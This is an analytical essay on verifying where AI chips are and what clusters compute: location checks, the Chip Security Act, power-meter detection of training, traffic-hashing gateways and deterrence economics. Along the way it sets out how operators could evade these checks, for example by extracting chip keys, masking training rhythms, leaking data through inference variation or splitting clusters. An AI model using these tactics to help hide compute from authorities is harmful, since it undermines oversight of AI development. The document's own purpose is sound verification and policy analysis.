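No signal travels faster than light, so the time a chip takes to reply to a message limits how far away it can be. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, describes how a check would work:

1. A "landmark server" at a known location sends a message to the chip.
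2. The chip sends back a reply that proves its identity, using a secret cryptographic key stored inside it.
3. The server measures the time between its message and the reply.

If the round trip takes *t* seconds and *c* is the speed of light, the chip's distance from the server is at most

*c* × *t* / 2,

or 150 kilometres for every millisecond. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of this speed, so the true limit is usually nearer 100 kilometres.

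Suppose the landmark server is in Singapore and the chip is supposed to be just across the border in Malaysia. A reply after 5 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 750 kilometres. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. A reply after 40 milliseconds proves very little, since the chip could be in Shenzhen or in Malaysia behind a slow network. Because an owner can add delay but can't remove it, the check can confirm that a chip is where it should be but can't prove that it has gone to China.

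Landmark servers have to be fairly close to the chips. The institute estimates that 100 to 500 new servers would be enough and would cost about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million in total. The firmware update might cost less than a million dollars. A demonstration with H100s used ordinary cloud servers, so the network might not need new hardware. GPS is less suitable because its signals don't get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake.

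Scher and Thiergart see the secret key as the main weakness. Someone who extracted it from a chip could install it in another device in Malaysia, which would answer correctly while the chip was used in China. Chips that are switched off or disconnected don't reply, and some owners disconnect them for good security reasons. A rule would have to specify how long a chip may go without replying before someone visits the site.

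Even a perfect location check doesn't show who controls a chip. In the earlier example of the Irish-owned cluster, all 50,000 H100s could reply from the right building while the developer in Singapore, or its undisclosed customer, decided what they computed. On-site counts have the same limit. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Nvidia had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. That count is useful evidence against smuggling, but it doesn't show who controls the chips.

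On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States must install its Fleet Intelligence software, which reports on the identity and location of chips. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the system covers more than 100,000 GPUs, a small part of the world's stock, and that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for customers that refuse. Before the announcement, participation was mostly voluntary and Nvidia didn't automatically receive every customer's location data, according to Tom's Hardware.

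TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that Nvidia has not given a start date or said how it will verify locations. Fleet Intelligence's cryptographic proof of identity works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The system can monitor the older H100 but can't offer the same proof that the chip is genuine.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, still a bill in early December 2026, would legally require such checks for chips that leave the United States. The original version, published by the U.S. Congress in May 2025, would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip. In June 2026, Bill Huizenga, a Republican and one of the Act's main sponsors, proposed adding a later, more flexible version to the House's annual defence bill (Huizenga, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm.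 Print 119–33*).

Under the June text, the department would have a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data-centre chips when someone exports them, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country. It could accept:

- regular audits or inventories at the customer's approved site;
- regular statements by a US-headquartered company, or another entity the department considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for;
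- location checks through a trusted landmark server;
- another mechanism that shows with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chips.

A company could therefore comply without using signal delay to track chips. A statement from the company that runs the chips is the weakest of these options, because it is another disclosure that someone has to verify. The text does, however, require that company to have continuous and secure control of the chips.

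The department could also keep a record of exported chips, with the location and "current end-user" of each, and demand information for it from anyone involved in making, selling or guarding the chips. This would be the closest thing to a chip register that American law has had. However, the text doesn't define "end-user", which could mean the cloud company or its tenant. If it means the cloud company, the record would show where a cluster is but not who controls it.

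The text also doesn't apply to chips inside the United States, and its requirement for a mechanism doesn't cover chips that are already abroad and stay where they are. It doesn't direct the department to require a kill switch, physical changes to hardware, or a device that disables a chip outside a permitted area. The department could waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and two other conditions were met.

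Some of these limits address critics' concerns. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that attackers could exploit the mechanism to locate chips in sensitive American systems or disable them. Leaving out a kill switch reduces the risk of chips being disabled more than the risk of them being located. Chip companies also fear that foreign customers will distrust tracked chips and buy from Huawei instead.

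The industry's claim that tracking may not work has become harder to defend. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, later said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment, but its decision to require Fleet Intelligence abroad also suggests that tracking is feasible. Nobody has tested at scale whether the checks would withstand a determined state.

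The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Act in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. By November the Act was in the Senate's version of the defence bill, but the White House had not endorsed it, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* reports. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to put it in the final bill, according to the journalist Maggie Eastland. Her sources said the text had changed little and might appear within days. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, as they have done every year for half a century. If the final text keeps the June deadline and becomes law in December 2026, the department's rule will be due in December 2027.

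### Combining methods

Since every method misses some sites, an authority would normally use several. Suppose satellite images have a 0.5 chance of revealing a particular undeclared cluster, electricity records 0.3 and informants 0.2. If the methods are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.28, so the chance that at least one finds it is 0.72. This figure covers only the first of the four steps of detection.

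The combined chance of detection is lower if the methods tend to miss the same clusters. Suppose half of all undeclared clusters are in ordinary data centres, where the three methods' chances of detection are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.35. The other half are in disguised buildings with their own generators and few staff, where the chances are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05. Each method's average is the same as before, but the combined chance is about 0.97 for the ordinary sites and 0.23 for the disguised ones, or 0.60 overall. The relevant figure for an owner who can afford a disguise is 0.23. In the worst case, electricity records and informants reveal only sites that satellites have already found, and the combined chance falls to 0.5.

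Adding methods also adds false alarms. If an authority screens 10,000 candidate sites and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the innocent ones, it gets about 100 false alarms. If five of the sites are undeclared clusters and it finds each with probability 0.72, it will also flag three or four of those. Only about one flagged site in 29 is therefore an undeclared cluster. A team of inspectors that needs a week for each flagged site will take about two years to check them all.

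The number of false alarms depends heavily on the size of the sites being sought. Above 10 megawatts, there are perhaps 335 to 1,325 known data centres to rule out, so a 1% error rate would produce 3 to 13 false alarms. At 100 kilowatts, the candidates include ordinary commercial buildings, and the same error rate would produce 10,000 false alarms per million candidates.

An authority can reduce false alarms by following up only sites that at least two methods flag, but it then misses more clusters. Suppose each of the three methods wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent sites, and the errors are independent. Following up every site that any method flags gives about 300 false alarms and a 0.72 chance of finding each cluster. Requiring at least two methods to agree reduces the false alarms to about 3, but also reduces the chance of finding each cluster to 0.25.

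Inspectors can use chip accounts to shorten the list of suspected sites while discarding fewer real ones. For example, they should visit a warehouse with an unusual cooling plant early if its tenant can't account for 12,000 H100s.

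## Checking what a declared cluster has been used for

Once an authority knows where a cluster is and how many chips it has, it still has to check the developer's claims about how the cluster has been used. Two of the tasks that Baker and colleagues set for verifiers are checking that declared uses are accurate and that the report omits no large use of the cluster.

Suppose a developer reports that it used a cluster to train one model and to serve another to customers. If it trained the first model on different data than it reported, a check of the report's accuracy should reveal this. If it also trained a third model without reporting it, an inspector could confirm every line of the report and still miss the violation.

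A developer with a job to hide will choose the method that is less likely to be caught. If the authority catches 95 per cent of false entries but only 30 per cent of missing ones, the developer will leave the job out, and the authority will have about a 30 per cent chance of finding it. Not every rule needs both checks. A rule that a company must run the model it advertises requires only a check that entries are accurate, and a cap on how much compute a company owns requires no check of use.

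An undeclared use can matter even if it takes up only a small share of a cluster's work. Running at 40 per cent of their peak 8-bit speed, 100,000 H100s carry out about 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations in a year. One per cent of that is 2.5 × 10²⁵, more than twice the EU's threshold for a model with systemic risk.

### Re-running a sample of the work

The most direct way to check a declared job is to do part of it again. For a training run, this would work as follows:

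1. During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights, along with the code and the data used between one checkpoint and the next.
2. It gives the verifier a hash of each record. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and it no longer matches if anyone changes the data.
3. The verifier picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random.
4. A secure computer starts from the first checkpoint of each pair, repeats the training and compares the result with the second.

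To check inference, the verifier would re-run a random sample of users' requests. Weights and training data are valuable secrets, so Baker and colleagues suggest a small "trusted cluster" for the re-runs. The verifier would supply and guard the chips, while the developer would control what information leaves the cluster, ideally only a pass or fail result.

If a share *f* of the work is undeclared or false, one random sample misses it with probability 1 − *f*. The chance that *n* independent samples catch it at least once is therefore

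1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

With *f* at 1 per cent and *n* at 300, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent.

| Share undeclared or false | 100 samples | 300 samples | 3,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 63% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 95% |

The formula doesn't include the size of the cluster, so 300 samples are as informative for 100,000 chips as for 1,000. The compute needed to re-run them depends on how often the developer saves checkpoints. With hourly checkpoints, a 90-day run has 2,160 segments, and repeating 300 of them takes 14 per cent of the original compute. With a checkpoint every minute, repeating 300 segments takes only 0.23 per cent. For a run on 100,000 chips, that is equivalent to about 230 chips running for 90 days, but the developer would have to store about 130,000 checkpoints.

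The formula holds only if the samples are random, the records are complete and the comparison is reliable. A developer that could predict the samples would make sure those records were correct, so it has to hand over the hashes before the verifier chooses the samples.

Completeness is the hardest condition to meet. Sampling the developer's records can help check the accuracy of declared uses, but it can't find a job the developer left out. To find omitted jobs, the verifier has to sample from something that covers everything the chips did, such as their running time or network traffic.

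The comparison can produce both false alarms and missed violations. An honest re-run may differ slightly from the original because computers round their results. The rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers, which can vary when many chips work in parallel. For inference, Baker and colleagues think developers could remove these differences fairly easily by fixing the random choices, the grouping of requests and the type of arithmetic. For training, the verifier would probably have to allow a margin of error.

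The verifier could also accept a false record. If it recognises only half of the false records it draws, the chance that 300 samples reveal a 1 per cent violation falls from 95 to 78 per cent. A developer might construct a record that passes a re-run although the training never happened as described. Extra tests would make this harder. For example, models tend to retain traces of their most recent training data, so the verifier can test a checkpoint for traces of the data that the developer says came just before it. Researchers have tried such tests in only a few experiments. Randomising the order of the training data is one of the stronger defences, but it doesn't suit reinforcement learning in which the model generates its own data as it trains.

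### Accounting for the chips' time

To find missing uses, a verifier can compare the work a cluster could have done with the work its developer declared. This is called compute accounting. In the simplest version, the verifier counts the hours for which the chips were running and calculates how many of them the declared work explains:

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation).

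The method's weak point is utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. Suppose 10,000 H100s run for 90 days, or 21.6 million chip-hours, and the developer declares 4.6 × 10²⁵ operations. If the chips ran at 30 per cent of their peak 8-bit speed, the declared operations would account for all of their time. At 40 per cent, they would account for only three-quarters of it, and the other 5.4 million chip-hours would be enough for about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, which is also above the EU's threshold. A dishonest developer with efficient software could therefore submit the same figures as an honest one with inefficient software.

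Baker and colleagues say utilisation can range from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, though about 50 per cent is common in training. They propose that the verifier assume a high value, so that a developer couldn't hide work by running more efficiently than expected. Honest developers with lower utilisation might then be unable to account for all their computing time. The verifier might help them improve their software, possibly for a fee, since greater efficiency would lower their power bills.

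Power measurements could help narrow down what a cluster has been used for. A verifier might estimate how many operations the chips performed from the electricity they used, but the energy per operation varies with the type of work, temperature and chip speed. The verifier might instead check whether power use over time fits the declared job. A few power meters can cover a whole data centre, but they also measure cooling and other equipment. Metering each chip is more precise but could require thousands of devices and changes to the servers.

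Baker and colleagues consider these methods suitable where a fairly small undeclared share is tolerable. That seems right, and it makes the largest clusters the hardest to check in absolute terms, because the same percentage error leaves more operations unaccounted for.

### Recognising training from a power meter

A power meter may be more useful for the simpler question of whether a site that claims to do only inference is also training a model. When many chips train a model together, their power use rises and falls in a steady cycle, typically about once a second, because in each step they calculate at high power and then exchange their results at lower power. Inference has no such steady cycle because requests arrive and finish at irregular times.

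In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether a meter for a whole site could detect this rhythm. Earlier researchers had distinguished training from other work with 97 per cent accuracy, but they used a fast probe on the power cables of a single GPU. A site meter is slower, and the signal reaches it mixed with the power use of everything else in the building. But a site meter is easier to install, and the operator can't falsify its readings if the verifier owns and guards it.

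The rhythm of a real training run speeds up and slows down, for example when a chip overheats. A test that looks for one fixed frequency can therefore lose it. Kimpson and colleagues instead used a tracker, a method that researchers also use in sonar and in searches for gravitational waves. It divides five minutes of readings into overlapping frames of 16 seconds and measures how far each frequency stands out in each frame. It then finds the path through the frames with the highest score:

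score = (total contrast along the path − total change in frequency) / number of frames.

The contrast is the logarithm of the power at a frequency relative to the typical power in that frame, and each change in frequency of 1/16 of a cycle per second lowers the score by one unit. A strong rhythm that drifts slowly gets a high score, while random fluctuations don't, because following them requires too many changes in frequency. The researchers set the threshold so that 1 per cent of simulated five-minute periods without a large training run exceeded it.

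When the operator did not try to hide training runs, the tracker detected at least 96 per cent of them. The fixed-frequency test it replaced did almost as well with a steady rhythm, but detected only 23 per cent of runs when the rhythm drifted moderately. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, the tracker found only a third of the runs.

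Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight ways in which an operator might try to hide training. Most had little effect on the tracker. The strongest hid the training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute periods, but a real run lasts for weeks, so the verifier can combine the evidence from many periods. Each period gets a p-value, the approximate probability that an innocent site would score at least as high, and the researchers convert this into a weight:

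weight = 1 / (2√p).

The test multiplies the weights as the readings come in and raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. A very clear period with *p* = 0.0002 has a weight of about 35, so two such periods are enough to raise the alarm. An unremarkable period with *p* = 0.5 has a weight of 0.71 and lowers the product. After a day, the test had caught at least 87 per cent of the runs that used the strongest evasion, with the false-alarm rate set at 0.1 per cent per run. Watching for longer would not have caught most of the others, because their weights did not grow on average.

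In small training experiments, evasion also required 93 to 267 per cent more compute to reach the same result, with the hardest method to detect at the lower end. At 93 per cent more, a run that would take 10,000 H100s 146 days would take about 282 days. This might deter a developer racing competitors, but the researchers measured the increase on a model with only 30 million parameters, so it could be quite different for a frontier model.

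All the power readings in the study were simulated. Kimpson and colleagues took the pattern for training from a published model based on measurements, but they had to construct the inference pattern themselves and haven't compared it with a real site. The detection rates are therefore predictions, which have yet to be tested on many GPUs with an external meter. Equipment that smooths a site's demand to help the electricity grid could also mask the rhythm, in which case the verifier would need a meter closer to the chips.

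The method also can't determine how much training took place or which model it produced. If a site is allowed to train small models but not large ones, the tracker may well respond to the permitted runs. The method is therefore best suited to sites that have declared no training.

### Recording traffic without trusting the operator's chips

To find out which model a cluster was training, a verifier needs more detailed evidence. The chips could provide it by keeping signed logs of the programs they run. But the operator has physical possession of the chips, and its government may have influence over their manufacturer. Baker and colleagues note that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind. If a hardware flaw could not be fixed, replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

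Separate devices on the network cables would avoid this dependence. Inside a cluster, they could record the data that chips exchange, but the fastest links carry around a terabyte a second, and tapping them would require changes to proprietary hardware. Links between servers are easier to reach but still carry about 100 gigabytes a second. That would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so a device could keep only samples or hashes. Nobody has yet worked out how to prove from such records that a cluster ran only the declared program.

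*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording traffic at the boundary of the data centre instead. A gateway would hash all data going in or out and send only the hashes to the verifier, while the operator kept the data. Later, the verifier would choose hashes at random, and the operator would have to produce the matching data in a secure facility, where re-running the declared work could show whether it explains the data. By the sampling formula, if 0.1 per cent of the records were false, 3,200 such checks would have a 96 per cent chance of detecting at least one.

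Simple optical splitters would give each side a copy of the signals from the other's equipment, so the two sides wouldn't need to agree on a chip they both trust. The operator could confirm that only hashes leave, and the verifier could confirm that the hashes are correct. The gateway would also standardise the timing and technical labels of the data packets, which an operator could otherwise use to send hidden messages. Where these labels have to be random, both sides would contribute to the random numbers.

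So far, Cankaya and colleagues have a design and a software simulation. The simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a single link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits a second, more than 2,500 times as much. Other researchers have built devices that clean traffic at the higher speed, so reaching it may not be hard. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

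A working gateway would make it harder for an operator to get the results of an undeclared job out of the cluster, provided that guards and inspectors ensure there is no other connection, but it wouldn't stop the operator from running the job. The largest remaining gap is the model's ordinary answers, because a re-run has to tolerate small variations in them, and those variations could carry hidden information. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak a terabyte, the size of a large model, in under three days. Making inference exactly repeatable would close much of this gap, and some current systems can already do this under fixed conditions.

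Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft published to invite corrections, proposes a broader plan that combines the gateway's hashes with devices inside the data centre and secure re-runs. The devices would record everything, and verifiers would check random samples afterwards. In the forum version, the operator can also supply a manifest that states which job each stretch of recorded traffic belongs to. A verifier could then sample from all the traffic and ask the operator to explain each sample, which would partly solve the problem of incomplete records. The equipment should cost less than 10 per cent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent.

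### When an honest operator is flagged

An alarm at a declared site may have an innocent cause. The power tracker detects a regular rhythm, which other loads can also produce, including some large-batch inference and the chips' own power controls. Such a load may recur every day at the same site, so repeating the test would not rule out a false alarm.

Random errors also add up. A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent for each five-minute period means almost three false alarms per site per day, which is why Kimpson and colleagues combine the periods. If a verifier ran the combined test on each day's data at 100 honest sites, a rate of 0.1 per cent would still produce about 37 false alarms a year.

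As in the search for undeclared sites, alarms are less reliable when violations are rare. If one site in 100 is hiding training on a given day and the verifier catches 87 per cent of such cases, about 90 per cent of alarms are correct. If only one site in 1,000 is hiding training, more than half of the alarms are false.

Re-runs have the same problem. Suppose 1 per cent of an honest developer's records fail to match because of rounding or faulty hardware. The chance of at least one mismatch in 300 samples is then 95 per cent, the same as the chance that a perfect comparison would catch a developer that had falsified 1 per cent of its records. The verifier should therefore count mismatches and compare the number with what testing has shown to be normal. In 300 samples, an honest developer would have about 3 mismatches and one that also falsified 1 per cent of its records would have about 6,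 which is too close to tell them apart reliably. With 3,000 samples the numbers would be about 30 and 60, and a difference that large would very rarely arise by chance.

Cankaya objects to treating every mismatch as a violation, because false alarms would quickly destroy an agreement between rival states. But if an operator can always blame a malfunction, it has less reason to fear detection. The two sides would need to test the equipment for typical errors beforehand and agree on a procedure for deciding whether a mismatch was a technical error or intentional. Cankaya's draft leaves the details of that procedure open.

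Baker and colleagues suggest a series of increasingly costly responses. The verifier would first ask for an explanation, then investigate the site with more samples and interviews, and then ask for more intrusive access. The last step, reserved for extreme cases, would be to demand that the operator switch off the cluster during the investigation. At the rent Anthropic agreed to pay for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, a false alarm that paused both would waste about $40 million a day.

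A power alarm is therefore more useful as a reason to request records than as proof of a violation. An operator whose batch inference caused the alarm could identify the job and let the verifier re-run part of it. An operator that had been training a model would have to either refuse, which an agreement could treat as a violation, or produce records that would hold up when the verifier checked a much larger sample than usual.

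## When an honest report costs less than concealment

An operator decides whether to report a job before it has to explain any power alarm, and that decision matters more than the explanation. Economists model the decision by comparing what the operator gains if concealment succeeds with what it loses if concealment fails, weighting each outcome by its probability.

### The deterrence condition

The modern version of this model is from Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, the reprint of an essay that the economist Gary Becker first published in 1968. He meant it to cover every kind of violation, including tax evasion. In his model, a person commits an offence if its expected utility is higher than that of the best other use of the same time and resources. Expected utility is the value a person places on each possible outcome, averaged according to the outcomes' probabilities. For an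 offence, Becker writes it as

*p* × *U*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) × *U*(*Y*),

where *Y* is the income from the offence, *f* is the punishment in money terms and *U* is the value the person places on a sum of money.

A company that cares only about its average profit is risk-neutral, and for such a company the expression reduces to *Y* − *pf*. With G for the gain from concealment and F for the penalty, concealment earns G − pF on average. If honesty earns nothing extra, it pays at least as well when

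p ≥ G / F.

In this formula the offender keeps the gain even after a conviction. Eide (1997), in *Economics of Criminal Behavior*, a survey of the field, compares it with a 1973 version by Brown and Reynolds in which a convicted offender loses the gain and also pays the penalty. Concealment then earns (1 − p)G − pF, and honesty pays when

p ≥ G / (G + F).

Suppose a company's gain from concealment and the penalty for it are both $100 million. If the company would lose the gain when caught, a 50 per cent chance of detection is enough to make it report honestly. If it would keep the gain, detection must be certain, and if the penalty is smaller than the gain, even certain detection is not enough. A developer that hides a training run loses the gain if the authority stops the run or forces the developer to withdraw the model. It keeps at least part of the gain if it has already earned money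 from the model or used it to build a better one.

Reporting and hiding also have costs of their own. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, include such costs in a model of AI trading agents, in which one agent has to justify its proposals to another that audits some of its claims. For a cluster, let H be the cost of an honest report, such as revealing a site's location to competitors, and C the cost of hiding, such as front companies and disguised cooling equipment. If detection takes away the gain, honesty pays when

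p ≥ (G + H − C) / (G + F).

The inequality printed in the paper has the two reporting costs swapped, but this version follows from the paper's payoffs. With a gain of $50 million and a penalty of $600 million, the required chance of detection, p, is 7.7 per cent without these costs. It falls to 5.4 per cent if honest reporting costs $5 million (H) and concealment costs $20 million (C). An authority can therefore encourage honest reporting without detecting more concealment, for example by keeping reports confidential. C also includes the cost of the extra compute that an operator needs to hide training from a power meter.

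### Two invented companies and two real penalties

Suppose a developer in New York files no disclosure statement for a year because hiding a shareholder's identity is worth $1 million to it. The penalty is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for the year. If the developer keeps its gain, it comes out $635,000 ahead even if it is certain to be caught (p = 1).

A second developer sells its models in the European Union and has a worldwide turnover of €20 billion. It gains €50 million by giving the Commission a false figure for training compute. At the maximum fine of 3 per cent of turnover, or €600 million, concealment loses money on average once the chance of detection, p, exceeds 50/600, or about 8 per cent.

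| | New York developer | EU developer |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from concealment | $1 million | €50 million |
| Fine | $365,000 | €600 million |
| Required p if the gain is kept | None is high enough | 8.3% |
| Required p if the gain is lost | 73% | 7.7% |

These figures use the maximum fine and ignore all other losses. If the Commission imposed only a tenth of the maximum, the EU developer's required p would rise to 83 per cent. In New York, other losses could matter more than the fine. For a developer with $500 million of revenue, a scandal that cost it 0.13 per cent of its sales would make up the missing $635,000. Even if the Attorney General also won the maximum of $1 million for a first violation, the required p for a kept gain would still be very high, at 73 per cent.

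### The chain of four steps

The p in these formulas is the chance of a sanction. Becker likewise defines his p as the overall probability that an offence ends in a conviction. Suppose the authority has a 0.8 chance of finding a false report, a 0.6 chance of attributing it to the right company, a 0.5 chance of proving it and a 0.8 chance of imposing the sanction. Then

p = 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.19.

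A fine of €600 million deters a company from concealment if its kept gain would be no more than about €115 million. An authority that mistook its 0.8 chance of finding false reports for p would expect the fine to deter concealment for kept gains of up to €480 million. It would wrongly expect the fine to deter companies whose kept gains fall between those two figures.

Some losses don't require all four steps. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed without waiting for proof of a crime. If a supplier's refusal to sell would cost the EU developer €100 million and requires only finding and attribution, its probability is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and it adds €48 million to the expected loss. Per euro of loss, this early sanction deters two and a half times as much as a fine that requires all four steps. It is also more likely to hit an innocent company, because the supplier can act without proof of a violation.

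Sanctioning honest companies by mistake also weakens deterrence. If an honest company faces a chance *e* of a mistaken sanction, and detection takes away a dishonest company's gain, the required chance of detection, p, becomes (G + *e*F) / (G + F). For the EU developer, a 5 per cent chance of a mistaken fine raises the required chance from 7.7 to 12.3 per cent.

A legislature could compensate for a low probability of detection, p, with a higher fine. Under the standard rule, which goes back to Jeremy Bentham, the fine should equal the harm divided by p (Polinsky and Shavell 2005, *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*). At p = 0.19, the fine would be about five times the harm. In the simplest model, the cheapest policy is to set the fine as high as possible and spend little on detection, because raising the fine costs the state nothing extra, while hiring more inspectors does cost money.

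However, p may fall when the fine rises. Polinsky and Shavell note that high penalties may make juries less willing to convict and offenders more careful to hide. If tripling the fine lowered the chance of proof from 0.5 to 0.2, p would drop to about 0.077, and the expected fine would rise only from €115 million to €138 million.

### Choosing how much to hide

A company with 20,000 chips can hide some of them and declare the rest, whereas Becker's offender either commits an offence or doesn't. Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo introduced this kind of choice in a 1972 model of tax evasion, where a taxpayer decides what share of their income to leave out. Eide compares the decision to an investor's choice between safe and risky assets. Reported income is safe, and unreported income earns more but may lead to a penalty.

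Suppose the authority finds either all the hidden chips or none. Each hidden chip costs the company $40,000 if the authority finds it and earns the company $10,000 if not. The chance of detection must then be at least 10,000/50,000, or 20 per cent, for the company to expect no profit from hiding chips. Below that, a risk-neutral company hides every chip.

A risk-averse company gives up some average profit for a smaller chance of a large loss. A common way to represent this is to measure *U* by the logarithm of the company's capital, so that halving its capital hurts as much as doubling it helps. With capital *W*, a gain *g* and a loss *l* per chip, the best number to hide is

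*W* × ((1 − p)*g* − p*l*) / (*gl*).

| p | Hidden by a risk-neutral company | Hidden by a risk-averse company |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20,000 | 18,750 |
| 10% | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| 15% | 20,000 | 6,250 |
| 20% | 0 | 0 |

Here, risk aversion reduces the number of hidden chips but doesn't change the p at which hiding stops. At 10 per cent, the risk-averse company declares 7,500 chips and hides 12,500, so an auditor shouldn't assume that a filed report is complete. With twice the capital, the company would want to hide twice as many. Eide gives the general result that evasion rises with income if people mind a given risk less as they get richer. The largest AI companies may therefore behave almost as if they were risk-neutral.

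Sometimes a company can't hide only part of its compute, for example when it must either declare a whole building or conceal it. Risk aversion then lowers the p needed to make disclosure worthwhile. If the EU developer had €1 billion of capital and the same logarithmic preferences, a 5.8 per cent chance of the €600 million fine would be enough, compared with 8.3 per cent for a risk-neutral company.

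Some companies may even prefer risk. A start-up about to run out of money has little to lose from a fine and may gamble on a hidden training run. Becker argues that offenders who respond more to a rise in p than to an equal percentage rise in the penalty must prefer risk, but Eide points out that this doesn't follow if detection takes away the gain, because a higher p then also makes losing the gain more likely. If G and F are both $100 million and p is 0.4, raising p by 10% lowers the average profit from concealment by $8 million, while raising F by 10% lowers it by $4 million.

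### Small clusters and sizes near a threshold

Satellite images and electricity records reveal large sites much more often than small ones, so p, the chance of detection, should rise with the size of the cluster. Sen, Wu and Ziani (2026) model a similar problem in *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* In their model, a company trains its AI on answers from a competitor's AI, a practice called distillation, and the chance of detection rises with the number of answers it uses. A regulator that detects distillation imposes a penalty and forces the company out of the market. Sen and colleagues prove that there is always a finite penalty that deters distillation completely.

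That result holds only if there is some chance of detection even at the smallest scale. In the case that Sen and colleagues work out in detail, the required penalty grows without limit as this chance approaches zero. For a cluster of 100 H100-equivalents in an ordinary commercial building, the chance of detection is close to zero.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the chance of detecting a hidden site with *n* chips is *n* / (*n* + 10,000). Each hidden chip earns its owner $2,000. If the site is detected, the owner loses that gain and pays a penalty of $8,000 per chip. The chance of detection needed to remove the expected gain from hiding is then 20 per cent at every size.

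| Hidden chips at the site | p | Average profit per chip | Average profit in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | $1,901 | $190,000 |
| 1,000 | 9% | $1,091 | $1.1 million |
| 2,500 | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 50% | −$3,000 | −$30 million |
| 100,000 | 91% | −$7,091 | −$709 million |

Concealment is profitable only below 2,500 chips, and the most profitable single site has about 1,200. This prediction depends on a penalty that grows with the size of the cluster. If the penalty were a fixed $20 million, the required detection probability *p* would be *n* / (*n* + 10,000), which equals the actual *p*, and hiding a large cluster would be no worse than hiding a small one. A flat fine can therefore cancel the advantage an authority gets from large sites being easier to detect.

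A company that wants to hide 12,000 chips might spread them over ten sites of 1,200. If the authority treats each site as a separate case, the chance of detection, p, is about 11 per cent per site, and the company does better by concealing the chips than by reporting them. But if the searches are independent, the authority has a 68 per cent chance of finding at least one of the ten sites, compared with a 55 per cent chance of finding a single site of 12,000. If one discovery leads investigators to the other nine, for example through the seller's records, splitting the cluster makes the company worse off.

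Reporting thresholds give companies just above the line another incentive to lie, because a small understatement lets them avoid the whole duty. Suppose the duty starts at 10,000 chips and avoiding it is worth $5 million to any company. Detection takes away that gain and adds a penalty of $45 million, so lying is profitable only if the chance of detection, p, is below 10 per cent. Suppose also that p equals the share of chips left out. A company with 10,500 chips that claims to have 9,900 leaves out 6 per cent and can expect to profit. A company with 11,000 that makes the same claim leaves out 10 per cent and breaks even, while one with 30,000 leaves out 67 per cent and would do much better to report honestly.

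The model therefore predicts unusually many claimed sizes just below 10,000. Some of those claims would be true, because a company with 10,500 chips could sell 600 of them or move them to an unlinked site instead of lying. An authority that sees this pattern has good reason to check the claims but can't tell from the figures alone who is lying.

### Detection before the run ends

A hidden training run needs to stay hidden only until it has produced something useful. If the authority detects ongoing runs at a constant rate *r* per month, the chance that it detects one within *t* months is

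1 − e^(−*rt*).

A detection rate of 10 per cent a month catches about 45 per cent of six-month runs before they end. Catching 90 per cent would require a rate of about 38 per cent a month.

A larger cluster finishes a training run sooner, which gives the authority less time to detect it. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 10,000 H100s need about 4.8 months for 10²⁶ operations, and the authority has a 38 per cent chance of catching the run in time. A cluster of 100,000 needs about two weeks, which cuts the chance to 5 per cent if the monthly detection rate is the same. The rate would have to be ten times as high to keep the chance at 38 per cent. If the model matters rather than the chips, the high visibility of a large cluster may therefore help less than the table of hidden sites suggests.

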